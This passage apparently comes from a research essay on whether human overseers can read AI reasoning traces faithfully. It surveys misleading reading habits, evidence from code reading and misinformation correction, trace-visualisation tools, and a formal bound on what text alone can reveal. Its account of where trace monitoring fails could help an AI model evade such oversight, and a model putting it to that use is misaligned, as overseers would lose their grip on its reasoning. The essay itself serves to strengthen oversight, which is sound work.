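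If this carries over to traces, overseers should learn what a trace can and can't show before they read one. Corrections afterwards would still be useful. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that correcting a false claim worked better than warning people in advance, though both helped. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that a correction works better when it reminds readers of the original claim.

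By these standards, a removal test that finds no effect is a poor correction, because it rules out one cause without supplying another. An overseer who learns only that "Broken eggs cannot be sold" had no effect may still use it to explain the answer. A report should work better if it names the sentence, notes that it seemed to explain the answer, and identifies a step that did have an effect. However, nobody in these experiments read a reasoning trace, and the correction concerned a fact in a story rather than a link between sentences.

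### Reading code out of order

Programmers commonly learn to read text out of its printed order. In *Eye Movements in Code Reading* (2015), Busjahn and colleagues tracked programmers' eyes and found that novices read code less linearly than prose, and that experts read it less linearly than novices. In *Programmers Use Slices When Debugging* (1982), Weiser found that programmers looking for a bug work with slices. A slice is the set of statements that can affect a particular value, wherever they appear in the program.

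Here is an invented program about the farmer's eggs:

1. trays = 4
2. price = 2
3. eggs = trays × 6
4. income = eggs × price
5. left = eggs − 3

If the value of "left" is wrong, the slice to inspect is lines 1, 3 and 5. Line 4 comes just before line 5 and also concerns eggs, but it can't affect the result, so a reader who linked neighbouring lines would start in the wrong place.

Programmers can learn to avoid this mistake because a programming language has fixed rules. Line 5 always uses the value of "eggs" and nothing else. Programmers can also check their understanding within seconds. If they change the price and run the program again, "left" is still 21, and anyone who expected it to change can see that they misread the program.

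The sentences of a trace have no such rules, and the grammar of "So 21 eggs are left" doesn't show which earlier words the model used. Overseers could still get feedback by predicting which deletion would change a later step, seeing the results of many runs, and trying again with another trace.

Readers might also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Someone who learned to avoid facts restated from the question would probably score higher on the test by Levy and colleagues without understanding anything else about the model. To rule this out, researchers would have to test trained readers on a different model and on harder problems. The comparison with programmers has a weakness too, because people who become experts may have read code differently from the start.

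### Help from the interface

Designers can also change what readers see instead of training readers. *When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a tool that turns a trace into a diagram. A language model identifies the premises of each checkable step. Other components search the web to check for factual errors in the trace and use a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows. The tool marks suspected errors in red and draws curved lines from each one to the later steps that depend on it.

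Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two traces. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.25 on average for locating errors and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread through the trace. The paper concludes that the tool works better than plain text, but it describes no group that read plain text and doesn't report how many errors participants found. Ratings are a weak substitute for that count, since participants in the study by Lim and colleagues liked the plan format best but located far fewer errors in it than in plain text.

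The error detector also needs careful supervision. On 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces, it found about 80 per cent of the errors, but only about 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. The designers chose to accept false alarms because a reader can check a short list of flagged sentences more easily than a whole trace.

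One participant, a mathematics undergraduate, used the tool on a 97-step trace that ended in a wrong answer. She followed the red lines back from the answer to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. The lines help readers find where an argument fails. But although they look like measurements, they come from another language model's reading of the trace, not from reruns.

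*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) compared a new format with ordinary text. In the new format, the model wrote its solution in self-contained steps, each with a labelled goal, premises and result, and users could click on a step to highlight the steps it referred to. Eighty people each checked four school mathematics solutions, two right and two wrong. If they reported a mistake, they could explain it and have the model continue from that step.

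| | Structured steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

Users found the structured format easier and more useful, but they did not judge solutions more accurately. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 5 percentage points to a loss of about 17. The last row covers only people who recognised at least one mistake. These were 13 of the 37 who saw structured steps and 24 of the 43 who saw ordinary text, a gap that could also be due to chance. The structured solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefits.

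The feature that lets the model continue from a chosen step is close to a real test of whether later text depends on that step. In Schröppel's design, though, the user adds a correction, so the new text shows how the model responds to the correction, not what the original step did. A version that left the step out and continued many times would measure the step's effect directly. Readers would then only need to learn when to ask for such a test and how to interpret it, which is much closer to what the Spanish students learned.

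### The habits compared

The table applies this evidence to five reading habits that could mislead overseers. Every verdict about traces is an extrapolation, because the evidence comes from other kinds of text and other tasks.

| Habit | Nearest evidence | Can training change it? | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking neighbouring steps | Expert programmers read code less linearly than novices, but people who know that order may mislead still rely on it | Probably in part, if readers get feedback | Low: code has fixed rules |
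| Trusting connectives | Noordman and colleagues' readers worked out the premise behind "because" when they had to answer a question about it | Yes for checking the logic, unclear for causal dependence | Moderate for logic, low for dependence |
| Filling gaps | Seifert and colleagues' students thought of more explanations, but at first rated the claim as equally well supported | Readers can learn to question a link they supplied, but may not stop supplying it | Low: no control group |
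| Favouring a coherent account | A specific warning roughly halved the use of retracted information | It can weaken, but seldom disappears | Moderate for news stories, low for traces |
| Positing a thinker | Sellier and colleagues' trained students relied less on character when explaining behaviour | Unknown | Very low: the test concerned people |

Coherence has the best evidence of the five, because Ecker and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with a baseline and measured what people inferred. But a retracted cause is only one way a coherent account can mislead. *Did he or didn't he?* notes that retracted claims about a person's character have had mixed effects, possibly because they often don't fit into a larger story. Warnings may therefore be most needed for traces that read smoothly.

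The closest result on the habit of assuming a thinker concerns correspondence bias, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. Students who had played the training game scored 2.38 on a scale of this bias, compared with 3.09 for the others (d = 0.63). An overseer does something similar when attributing a "wait" to a careful temperament instead of to how developers trained the model. But the students never had to consider whether there was a person behind the behaviour.

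### The limit set by the text

No amount of practice can tell readers which of two possibilities is true if both would produce the same text. Let T stand for everything a reader knows, including the trace and any experience of how the model behaves. Let Y be the step that actually mattered. A reader who has to name one step can do no better than choose the most probable one every time:

highest possible accuracy = average over T of max P(Y = y | T)

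The maximum is over the steps y that the reader could name. Suppose 100 traces look alike in every way a reader could notice. In 60, the later step depended on the plan, and in the other 40 it depended on a restated number. The reader does best by naming the plan every time, which is right in 60 cases. Training can teach the reader these odds, but not how to tell the two kinds of trace apart.

A reader who began at 29 per cent would still more than double that score by learning the odds. The limit for real traces is unknown, but Du and colleagues' trained critics did poorly on correct answers, which suggests that it can be low.

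The odds also vary with the model and the kind of problem. An overseer who learned from one model's traces that plans usually matter might do worse on a newer model that reaches its answer before it writes a plan. Programmers seldom have this problem, because programming languages change slowly and their designers publish the changes. Overseers would have to practise again on fresh runs from each new model.

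A rerun raises the limit because it adds something new to T. If the reader of those 100 traces could see what the model wrote without the plan, they could spot many of the 40 exceptions, though overdetermination and chance would still hide some.
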